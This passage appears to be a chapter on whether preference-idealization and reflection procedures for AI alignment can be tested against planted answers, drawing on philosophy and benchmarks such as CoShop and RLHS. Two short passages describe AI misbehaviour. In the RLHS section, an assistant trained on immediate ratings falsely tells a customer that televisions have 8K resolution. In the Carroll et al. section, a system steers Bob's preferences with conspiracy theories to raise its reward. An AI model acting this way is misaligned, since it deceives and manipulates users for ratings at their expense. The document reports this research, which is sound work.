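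A *reflective equilibrium* is philosophers' term for the stable end point of adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases to fit each other. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), researchers have built several formal models of this process and simulated when different individuals reach the same equilibrium. If Clara reached the same equilibrium whatever order she considered the arguments in, her designer would not have to choose an order. But this would not show that the equilibrium was right. Carlsmith, for example, imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it.

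### Knowing everything about the agent

Clara's original program didn't specify which argument she would hear first. Even a complete description of an agent may not determine what it wants. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated this problem with an agent that he offered as a test for anyone who proposes to extract or extrapolate human preferences.

The agent has a hidden part and a conscious part. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power but can't act. The conscious part controls everything the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and any other goals the hidden part gives it. The hidden part influences it by giving it pleasure and pain, and by rewriting those goals when circumstances change.

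Such an agent might be devoted to number theory because its hidden part expects mathematics to bring it status. The conscious part does the talking and doesn't know about the hidden part, so the agent sincerely says it loves mathematics for its own sake. Later it might find mathematics a waste of time and say, just as sincerely, that it wants to go into politics and help people. If it gains power, it may lose interest in helping people too.

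There is nothing left to discover about how this agent works, but Dai found three candidates for its preferences:

- *The hidden part's wants.* If the agent is a single individual, number theory is only a means to status. Programs are full of subroutines with goals of their own, and nobody counts those among the program's real preferences.
- *The conscious part's wants.* Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. But these wants change, so the answer would depend on the day on which someone extracted them.
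- *A compromise between the two.* Dai thought that the economist Robin Hanson favoured this, but wasn't sure he understood the reason for it.

We can't determine what the agent would want on reflection by looking for goals that fit its behaviour, just as we couldn't for Alice. The wish for status fits its career as a whole, and the love of mathematics fits what it does this year.

Dai's question is partly about what the agent wants now, and it is harder to say what the agent would want on reflection. Suppose the conscious part knows more, which is one of Yudkowsky's conditions, and this includes knowing how the hidden part has been using it. It might give up mathematics as a trick, or it might decide that it loves mathematics regardless of how the love began. Dai's description doesn't determine which. A designer could add a line of code to settle it, but would then be choosing the answer.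 The designer would also have to decide whether the hidden part can keep rewriting goals while the conscious part reflects.

The question may still have an answer, since there could be a good philosophical argument for one of the candidates. But that argument would have to rely on something beyond the facts about the mechanism, and the designer plants only those facts.

### Agents whose rewards change

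An agent's values can change through reflection or manipulation, and a procedure for idealizing the agent must include changes from reflection but exclude those from manipulation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine whether a complete description of the changes is enough to tell the two apart.

In their model, a person's reward function depends on a *cognitive state* θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's action can change θ as well as the outside world. The total reward over H steps is then

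Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over the steps t. The formula is incomplete until someone says which θ to use, because the person may judge the same event differently before and after a change. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently assigns a reward of −100 to being shown one. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns it +100. Suppose, for illustration, that the system shows him one at each of ten steps, and that leaving him alone throughout would earn 0.

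| Reward function used | Total for ten conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 |

Most people will want to use Bob's initial reward function. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, the story could be about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, with a boy who hates the lessons at first and is later glad to have had them. Every number in the table stays the same, yet many people would now side with the later self. Since the numbers don't determine which self to side with, a designer who plants all of them still hasn't planted what the agent would want on reflection.

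Using the initial reward function can also go wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that maximized his initial reward would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then value each step at −10.

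Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the table. Each either encourages influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can do very little. One of the cautious ones allows the system to act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. In Bob's case, this means the system must leave him alone, and the same rule would stop the piano teacher from giving lessons.

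Another of the eight is to choose one reward function as correct and judge everything by it. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's proposal in this group. They don't object if the chosen function leads to good results, but they say that choosing it means taking a moral position. They also doubt that a person has a single "true reward function" of this kind. If there is one, they don't expect anyone to be able to observe it, because the ideal conditions for stating it can't be created.

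Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that every reward function and every possible change is known. In practice someone would have to learn these from behaviour, but they say the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even without uncertainty. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, so the examples show that the eight objectives can fail, but not how often they would fail with real people.

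Kanwal and Tran would rather govern how preferences change than satisfy any one set of them. Among other things, they want the changes to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They also note that people already approve of some deliberate shaping of preferences, such as moral education and the treatment of addiction. These aims are sensible, but a designer who used them as a standard would need to know what Bob endorses on reflection, and Bob the conspiracy theorist may reflect on how his preferences changed and approve.

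### Would a better-informed self know?

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly which changes of mind have authority over us. If one of them has succeeded, a designer could use the result as an independent standard. Many give this authority to the changes that full information would produce, and their theories are called *full-information accounts* of a person's good. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asks who "we" are and which conditions are ideal, and a designer would have to settle both questions before recording an answer.

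In Peter Railton's version, the agent's fully informed self acts as an adviser. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains this with Railton's example of Lonnie, who is unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk wouldn't, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie regardless of what he thinks.

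A designer could easily plant this case by giving a synthetic Lonnie a wish to be healthy and a body that needs clear liquids. But as Zhuang observes, the example is about means, because Lonnie wants the liquids for the sake of his health. Zhuang's own example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. The question is whether David would want music for its own sake.

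Zhuang argues that Railton's account fails whether or not an observer can tell what an informed David would want. If the observer can't tell, the account risks being circular, because David's good rests on what David thinks is good. If the observer works it out from David's present love of music, David's good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If the observer works it out from what David would become, it is unclear why this should matter to a David who now feels nothing for music.

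The charge of circularity seems hasty, because there could be a fact about what the informed David would want even if nobody can discover it. But researchers couldn't use an undiscoverable fact as ground truth.

Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible and that its advice would have authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must have empathy to know how her friends feel. If she has none herself, she may not care what such an adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends full-information accounts by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates them, which would give the woman a reason to listen only if she wishes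 she were kinder.

Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate two very different lives, such as a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined obtuseness. Appreciating each life takes a certain kind of person, and someone who could appreciate both might have no settled character left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests that Rosati might accept an account that used everything the person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know.

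Don Loeb, David Velleman and David Sobel raised similar doubts about whether anyone could have an accurate idea of every life open to them. Sobel's example was that a person who has already experienced many first kisses can't experience another as someone who has never been kissed would. An adviser who has to have all the experiences must have them in some order, and the order matters, as it did with Clara's arguments.

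### A watch and a bowl of ice cream

Another objection starts from the first premise of the argument about testing. David Enoch made it in 2005 with the example of a watch, as Sobel (2009) recounts in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to look after the battery.

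Enoch applies this to philosophers who think that a person's desires make things good for that person. Replacing the person's actual desires with informed ones seems like improving an instrument, which would make sense if desires tracked a good that already existed. These philosophers deny that such a good exists, so Enoch argues that their own view gives them no reason to idealize desires.

Sobel answers with the example of testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has the person clean their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. The tester has good reasons for these steps without knowing which flavour will win, because the steps give the person an accurate idea of what each flavour is like. Sobel thinks desires should be idealized for the same reason, since a desire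 based on an accurate idea of an option is more truly a desire for that option. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are badly matched, wants a marriage that isn't available.

This is a good answer to Enoch, and it weakens the argument about testing, because it shows that someone can have reasons to prefer one procedure to another without knowing the correct output. But the answer supports only changes that make the person's idea of the options more accurate, and philosophers disagree even about how far those changes should go. According to Sobel, Lewis required a perfectly accurate imagination, Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and others require full information.

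The ice-cream test also doesn't show how to handle Clara's case. The tester varies the order because toothpaste distorts the taste of ice cream, and there is a fact about what the ice cream tastes like without it. When Clara hears argument A after argument B, it isn't clear that B has distorted anything, because she may have understood both arguments perfectly in either order. Sobel himself says the example isn't evidence for his view of well-being beyond matters of taste.

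Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in such theories. After several decades of work, philosophers still have no agreed standard that a designer could use.

### Choosing an idealization

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for a person, but he doubts that anything picks out one idealization as the right one. He considers three things that might.

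One possible standard for reflection is full information about the world. This seems neutral, since a person who has it isn't missing any facts. But if Clara can't work out from what she knows now how to weigh her son against a charity, it is hard to see why knowing everything would help. Another option is to copy the standards of reasoning that work in physics or mathematics, where there are answers to check them against. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* supports reflective equilibrium in a similar way, by linking it to greater accuracy and truthfulness. Carlsmith asks why standards justified by their success in finding independent truths should govern a subject that, on this view, has none.

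Another option is to use the person's own wishes about how to reflect. Yudkowsky does this when he asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But wishes about how to reflect can conflict too, and it isn't clear why they should outrank the person's other desires. If Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should win. Someone might also be mistaken about how to reflect. For example, they might want to settle their beliefs early and never look at the evidence again.

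That suggests asking how the person would choose to reflect if they were idealized. Carlsmith replies that a procedure can pass this test too easily. If a procedure brainwashes him into wanting only paperclips, he will afterwards approve of it because it led him to pursue paperclips. Clara's case is a smaller example. She ends up favouring the charity if she hears A last, but whichever she hears last, she can approve just as sincerely of the order that led to her conclusion.

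Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. One could define what Carlsmith values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving every step. But he would then wonder why the definition doesn't use a hundred copies or a billion years, or have someone check the copies who approve the steps.

The idealizations may still agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about everything else. A designer could use this agreement to reject an absurd procedure, but not to choose between two sensible procedures that give Clara's house to different people.

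Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide, at least in part, which of their possible idealized selves to listen to. When a friend was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith responded that the friend could reject that self's authority. If this is right, part of what Clara would want on reflection depends on a choice she hasn't made. Her designer can make that choice for her, but can't know it in advance as a fact about her.

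### What if there is a correct answer?

Carlsmith's discussion assumes that no independent truth about value exists. *Moral realists* hold instead that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, there may well be a correct answer about who should get Clara's house, and a good process of reflection is one that tends to find it. Enoch's watch is then the right comparison, and it makes sense to check the battery.

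But a designer can't make such an answer true by writing it down. The designer can stipulate that Clara's weight is 0.5 because they invented Clara, but on this view they didn't invent what people owe their children. To plant the answer, they would first have to know it, and any error in their opinion would carry over into the test. They could use cases where they felt certain, such as an agent that begins by enjoying cruelty and ought to stop, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think that idealized attitudes always converge on the truth from those who think that they may not. If the second group is right, a procedure could correctly report that a cruel agent would still want to be cruel on reflection.

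A *constructivist* holds instead that the right procedure makes its output correct. On this view, nothing outside the procedure could show that the output was wrong, so there is no independent answer to test it against. A designer could run the right procedure slowly and carefully, record the result and use it to check a quicker version. This would test the quicker version, which would be valuable if the full procedure takes a thousand years. It would not test the full procedure, because its output would be compared only with itself.

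One kind of constructivist has a better reply to the argument. They hold that a procedure is right for an agent because the agent is committed to it, and a designer can plant a commitment. The designer could build a Clara who wholeheartedly wants to hear every argument once, in alphabetical order, and to act on whatever she then thinks. On this view, the designer knows without consulting the method under test that she would leave the house to her son. The method has to discover both her commitment and what it would lead her to choose. The fourth premise is then false for this agent, because the process the designer wrote in is the right one.

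The reply succeeds if the view behind it is correct, but the test can't show that it is. Suppose Clara were committed to hearing only argument B and then closing her mind. The same constructivist would have to record "her son" again, while a defender of full information would insist that she hear argument A too. The two would score the same procedure differently, and more runs of the test wouldn't settle who was right.

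Such an agent may also have little in common with people. Carlsmith thinks most people have no explicit plan for working out their values, and that any plan implicit in their habits may give different results depending on what they happen to read or even on the weather. A designer can plant a commitment in Clara because she has no other views about how to reflect, whereas a person usually has several and would need to reflect to decide between them.

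## Which parts of idealization can be tested with a planted answer?

The four conditions that Yudkowsky lists for idealization describe several operations. Some of these can correct only an agent's beliefs or planning and leave its objective unchanged. In those cases, a designer can calculate the right answer in advance, and a procedure can get it wrong. The argument that nobody can plant the result of reflection depends on treating idealization as a single operation.

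### Knowing more

A designer can test the first condition, "knew more", by giving an agent fixed utilities and a false belief. The known answer is what the agent would choose with the same utilities and true beliefs.

Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. The fridge has lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring lemonade because you imagine she would want it if she knew what you know. Whether you are right depends on how she ranks drinks. Suppose a designer builds a synthetic friend with a utility of 3 for orange juice, 2 for water and 1 for lemonade, and gives her the false belief that the fridge contains orange juice. The known answer is water, so a procedure that picks lemonade as the closest substitute for juice fails. A procedure being tested can't read the utilities, so it has to infer them from the friend's earlier choices and then apply them to a situation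 she has misjudged.

The designer also has to decide which beliefs to correct. In another of Arbital's examples, the fridge does contain orange juice, but the juice is poisonous. A friend who learns only that there is juice will do worse than one who thinks there is none and drinks water. In a small synthetic world, the designer can avoid this problem by correcting every belief. The order of the corrections then doesn't matter, unlike the order of the arguments Clara heard, because every order leads to the same set of true beliefs.

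We must also stipulate that new facts change the friend's beliefs but not her utilities. Suppose an agent stops wanting chicken after learning how farmers keep the birds. If the designer gave the agent only a liking for chicken, its utilities have changed, and the planted numbers don't determine the answer. If the designer also gave it a dislike of animal suffering, only its beliefs have changed, and the answer follows from the planted numbers. Whether "knew more" has a known answer can therefore depend on how much of the agent's motivation the designer specified.

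### Thinking longer

To test "thought faster", the designer gives the agent fixed utilities and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The known answer is the plan the agent would make if it looked all the way to the end.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to rewards of 3, −5 and 10 over three steps. The right door leads to a reward of 1 and then nothing.

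| Steps considered | Total for the left door | Total for the right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | Left |

The correct answer is the left door. A procedure that gives the agent one extra step of thought will report the right door. That accurately predicts what a slightly more thoughtful agent would do, but it is a worse choice than the agent's first one. The designer should therefore score procedures against the full plan, or else say exactly how much extra thought they are meant to add. The designer must also have decided that the short horizon is a limitation and not a preference for the near future, which Alice's two designers disagreed about.

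The calculation requires utilities that rank the options consistently. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A designer can easily plant these preferences, but no amount of planning can derive a favourite topping from them. Arbital suggests working out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends too much on how someone explains this to them, it suggests using another method, such as letting them choose from all three toppings at once. These are sensible ways to help, but a designer who recorded either result as the known answer would be choosing a method of idealization.

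Arbital's version of "thought faster" also covers more than planning, because it has people consider all the arguments. In its example, a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations over time could talk someone out of taking revenge on the Capulet family. If the agent already wants fewer deaths and learns from the conversation that revenge will lead to more, deeper planning would give the same result, so the designer knows the answer. If the conversation makes the agent care more about the Capulets, the result doesn't follow from its present utilities, and the designer needs a rule for how arguments change values, as Clara's designer did.

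### Changing what one wants

The remaining two conditions nearly always require such a rule. Arbital replaces "were more the people we wished we were" with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. A designer can test a procedure on the self-knowledge part.

In Arbital's example, a woman wants to outlaw green shoes and believes she is acting out of kindness, but a printout of her emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. Suppose a designer builds a synthetic version of her that scores the ban by adding 0.2 for public safety, 0.5 for bitterness and −0.4 for inconvenience. The total is 0.3, so she supports the ban. The designer knows that most of her support comes from bitterness, so they can mark a procedure wrong if it attributes her support to concern for safety.

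Whether she would still want the ban after reading the printout depends on how much of her bitterness she sets aside. If she sets it all aside, her total falls to −0.2 and she opposes the ban. If she only halves it, her total is 0.05 and she still supports the ban. According to Arbital, the printout would probably change her mind, but self-control raises further questions about which parts of the self ought to control which others. The designer has to answer those questions before recording a result.

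To test "had grown up farther together", the designer plants several agents and a rule for how they influence one another. Suppose three agents give a charity weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If each agent keeps moving its weight towards the group's average, all three end at 0.5. If each is influenced only by agents whose weights are within 0.2 of its own, no weight changes. A procedure can predict either outcome correctly, but someone still has to decide which kind of influence counts as growing up together.

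| Condition | What the designer plants | Known answer | What the designer stipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Fixed utilities and a false belief | The choice under true beliefs | Facts change beliefs and not utilities |
| Thought faster | Fixed utilities and a short planning horizon | The full-depth plan | The short horizon is a limitation and not a preference |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Desires, and a wish to have different ones | The desires after the wish takes effect | How far the wish overrides the desires |
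| Had grown up farther together | Several agents with different values | Their values after they influence one another | Who influences whom, and how much |

A designer who accepts the stipulation can calculate the answer for the first two conditions with ordinary decision theory. For the last two, the answer depends on which rule is stipulated.

Reflection can still help an agent whose objective is fixed, by correcting its false beliefs and short-sighted plans. Much of the help people need is of this kind, and a procedure that fails on a synthetic agent with a known objective shouldn't be trusted with a person.

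### Shoppers who learn what they want

The most elaborate test of this kind comes from online shopping. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that real shoppers often can't answer questions about their preferences, whereas most simulated users can answer any such question. For example, someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of the lugs on the sole, and so have no view on how deep they should be.

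In their model, CoPref, a simulated shopper has a target item and a list of the features she has formed preferences about so far. The list starts short, and what it takes to add a feature depends on the feature:

- *Search features*, such as price or size, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need examples, because the shopper knows what she likes when she sees it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell until someone tells them the difference.

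Once a feature is on the list, the shopper prefers whatever the target item has.

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark, CoShop, from this model. It has 100 shoppers for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books), and each catalogue contains 26,637 to 39,050 items. Every shopper represents a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated at least 4 out of 5. An assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model that sees only the preferences formed so far then picks one for the shopper, and the assistant succeeds if the pick is the target. Keeping the preferences in a list outside the language model should make these shoppers follow their assigned tastes more closely than the simulated users in PRISM-X followed those of the people they represented.

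Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them in conversation. Even with shoppers who could answer any question, GPT-5.2 succeeded only 57.0 per cent of the time, and its success rate fell to 27.7 per cent with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent on any catalogue. All five asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations, so the shoppers formed no preferences about credence features.

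Some shoppers failed to recognize the target when they saw it. GPT-5.2 included the right garment among its five recommendations for 65 per cent of the clothes shoppers, but only 56 per cent picked it. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44 to 61 per cent, and the success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Newer models may do better. Some errors also come from the program that identifies which features an assistant has mentioned, as it was right about only 74 per cent of questions.

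In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues fix the known answer before the conversation, and nothing the assistant says can change it. They achieve this by stipulating how a shopper's preferences form. A single example or explanation is enough for her to form a preference, and she never revises or forgets one. They acknowledge that real preferences are probably less stable and take more steps to form.

The more important stipulation is that every new preference matches the target, the garment a real customer bought. If she bought a sweater without a yoke (a structured panel across the shoulders), the synthetic shopper wants a sweater without one as soon as someone explains what a yoke is. The average clothes shopper starts with about 4 preferences and can form about 37, all copied from one garment. The real customer may never have noticed most of these features, and might have bought something else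 if she had. So the planted answer, which is meant to be what she would want if she were better informed, comes from a choice she may have made without that information.

The simulated shoppers discover preferences that the designers have already fixed, although Saracay and colleagues describe shoppers as constructing their preferences. A shopper who constructed her preferences might come to like cropped sweaters because the first one she saw was cropped. She would have no single target, so the benchmark could not score the conversation.

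Saracay and colleagues also ran a study with 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation.

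This is reasonable evidence that people lack ready-made preferences about some features and will state one after some help, but not that the stated preference was the right one. Any written answer counted, and some participants may have written something because the form asked them to. Participants didn't see a second set of examples, which might have led to a different answer, and they weren't asked again a month later to see whether the preference had lasted. They also had no target item, so the study couldn't test whether preferences formed this way match one.

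### Asking after the outcome

Another way to find out what people would want if they knew more is to wait until they learn more. Companies often train assistants on the ratings that people give right after a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. An assistant can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the options had it, when neither did.

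Liang and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate what the customer would do next and how it would turn out, and collected the rating after that. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects the first of these quantities and a later rating the second:

E[U(s; θ)] with s drawn from b

E[U(s; θ)] with s drawn from P

Here U is the customer's utility, s is the state of the world, θ is the customer's preferences, b is the customer's beliefs after the conversation, and P is the simulator's prediction. The preferences are the same in both lines, so this is Yudkowsky's first condition in symbols. The assistant's claims can change b, but they can't change P if the simulator isn't given them, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. This is true even when the simulator is inaccurate, although the customer then rates an outcome that might not happen.

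The planted answer comes from a table of product features that the assistant can see and the customer can't. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $800 for an 8K television when another was available for $600 scores 0.75. Liang and colleagues calculate the score without using anyone's rating, so it doesn't depend on the procedure under test.

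In simulation, training on immediate ratings made customers steadily more satisfied while their planted utility fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both. Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, each of whom received a shopping requirement and talked to one chatbot.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
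|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Planted utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly distinguish the chatbots, but the later ratings are higher for the one that earned more planted utility. So for correcting false beliefs about a product, asking people afterwards gave a better answer than asking them at the time. The researchers could check this against the planted utility instead of relying on the ratings alone.

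But the experimenters told the participants what to want, as in the Lunar Lander study, so hindsight could only correct beliefs about how to get it. Someone who chose her own television might find after a month that she can't see the difference between 8K and 4K, and Liang and colleagues' score doesn't account for that discovery. Living with a purchase may also change what a person values. The students who valued a mug more highly once they owned it had learned little about mugs in the meantime. If a real customer likes a television more after she buys it, a researcher would need to know whether she has learned something or merely become attached to it.

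### Simulating reflection itself

In the formal model of reflective equilibrium that Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) present in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, an agent has a set of *commitments*, the sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, a set of principles meant to account for them. The two together receive a score:

Z = α₁A + α₂S + α₃F

A measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. S is higher when a few principles imply many things. F measures how faithful the commitments are to the agent's initial ones. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The agent picks the theory with the highest score for its current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score for that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

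One of their examples has two principles, called P and Q here, and five judgements, a to e. P implies a, b and c, and rules out d. Q implies c, d and e, and rules out b. The agent starts out accepting Q, a, b and c, which is inconsistent. It could keep Q and give up a and b, or adopt P and give up only Q. Either way, it can end with one principle whose implications match its commitments exactly, so A and S are both 1. F is 1 − (n/7)², where n is the number of starting commitments it gives up and 7 is the number of sentences. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 on A, S and F, adopting P scores 0.998 and keeping Q scores 0.992, so the agent adopts P.

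That seems reasonable, but the model counts all commitments equally. A person who was certain of Q and only faintly inclined towards a and b would probably have kept Q. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the model could include strengths of commitment. In another of their examples, the agent starts with all five judgements and neither principle. P and Q then lead to equally good results, and the program breaks the tie at random.

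Beisbart and colleagues tested the step-by-step process by having a computer search all possible combinations of theory and commitments for the highest score. The process ended at a combination with that score in 95 per cent of 500 runs from random starting commitments, and in 88 per cent of another 500 runs with random weights.

This known answer doesn't depend on the steps the agent takes, but it does depend on the standard that guides them, because the exhaustive search maximizes the same Z. The test resembles the constructivist's check of a quick procedure against a slow one, and it shows that revising theory and commitments in turn is a good way to maximize Z. It doesn't show that someone who reflected well would maximize Z. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the process from its target and leave open whether the weights belong to the method, depend on the topic or are up to the agent.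 They also mention the view that following the right process is what justifies the result. On that view, the highest score would be the wrong thing to check against.

Later simulations show how often the model gives a single answer. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model from 26,000 starting points and counted only full equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly the agent's commitments. The process could reach a full equilibrium from 13,621 starting points. From 77 per cent of these, it always reached the same one. From the rest, it could reach different ones, depending on how the program broke ties. Agents with different starting commitments on the same topic usually reached different equilibria. Among 2,444 pairs in which each agent had only one possible equilibrium, both agents reached the same one in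 648 pairs, or 27 per cent.

Freivogel doesn't think this makes reflection arbitrary. On a typical topic, 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments led to only about 22 equilibria. But on all 30 topics examined this way, every sentence that agents accepted in one equilibrium was rejected in another. A designer could build a test from the 77 per cent of starting points that lead to a single equilibrium. The answer would still depend on the weights, which Freivogel chose because they often produce full equilibria.

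Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model in a technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They found that no version was best overall and that the results depended heavily on the weights, the topic and the starting commitments. Two versions change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people revise their views. These versions ended at the highest possible score less often as the number of sentences increased.

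One reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, not counting their negations, which is more than any topic that Freivogel and Cacean simulated. With 25 sentences, the original model would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments each time the agent revised them. Computing the known answer therefore becomes impractical well before the agent has as many views as a person.

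Groups add a further difficulty, which bears on Yudkowsky's last condition. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. To record one answer for what a group would want on reflection, a designer would have to add rules that make its members converge, and those rules would help determine the answer.
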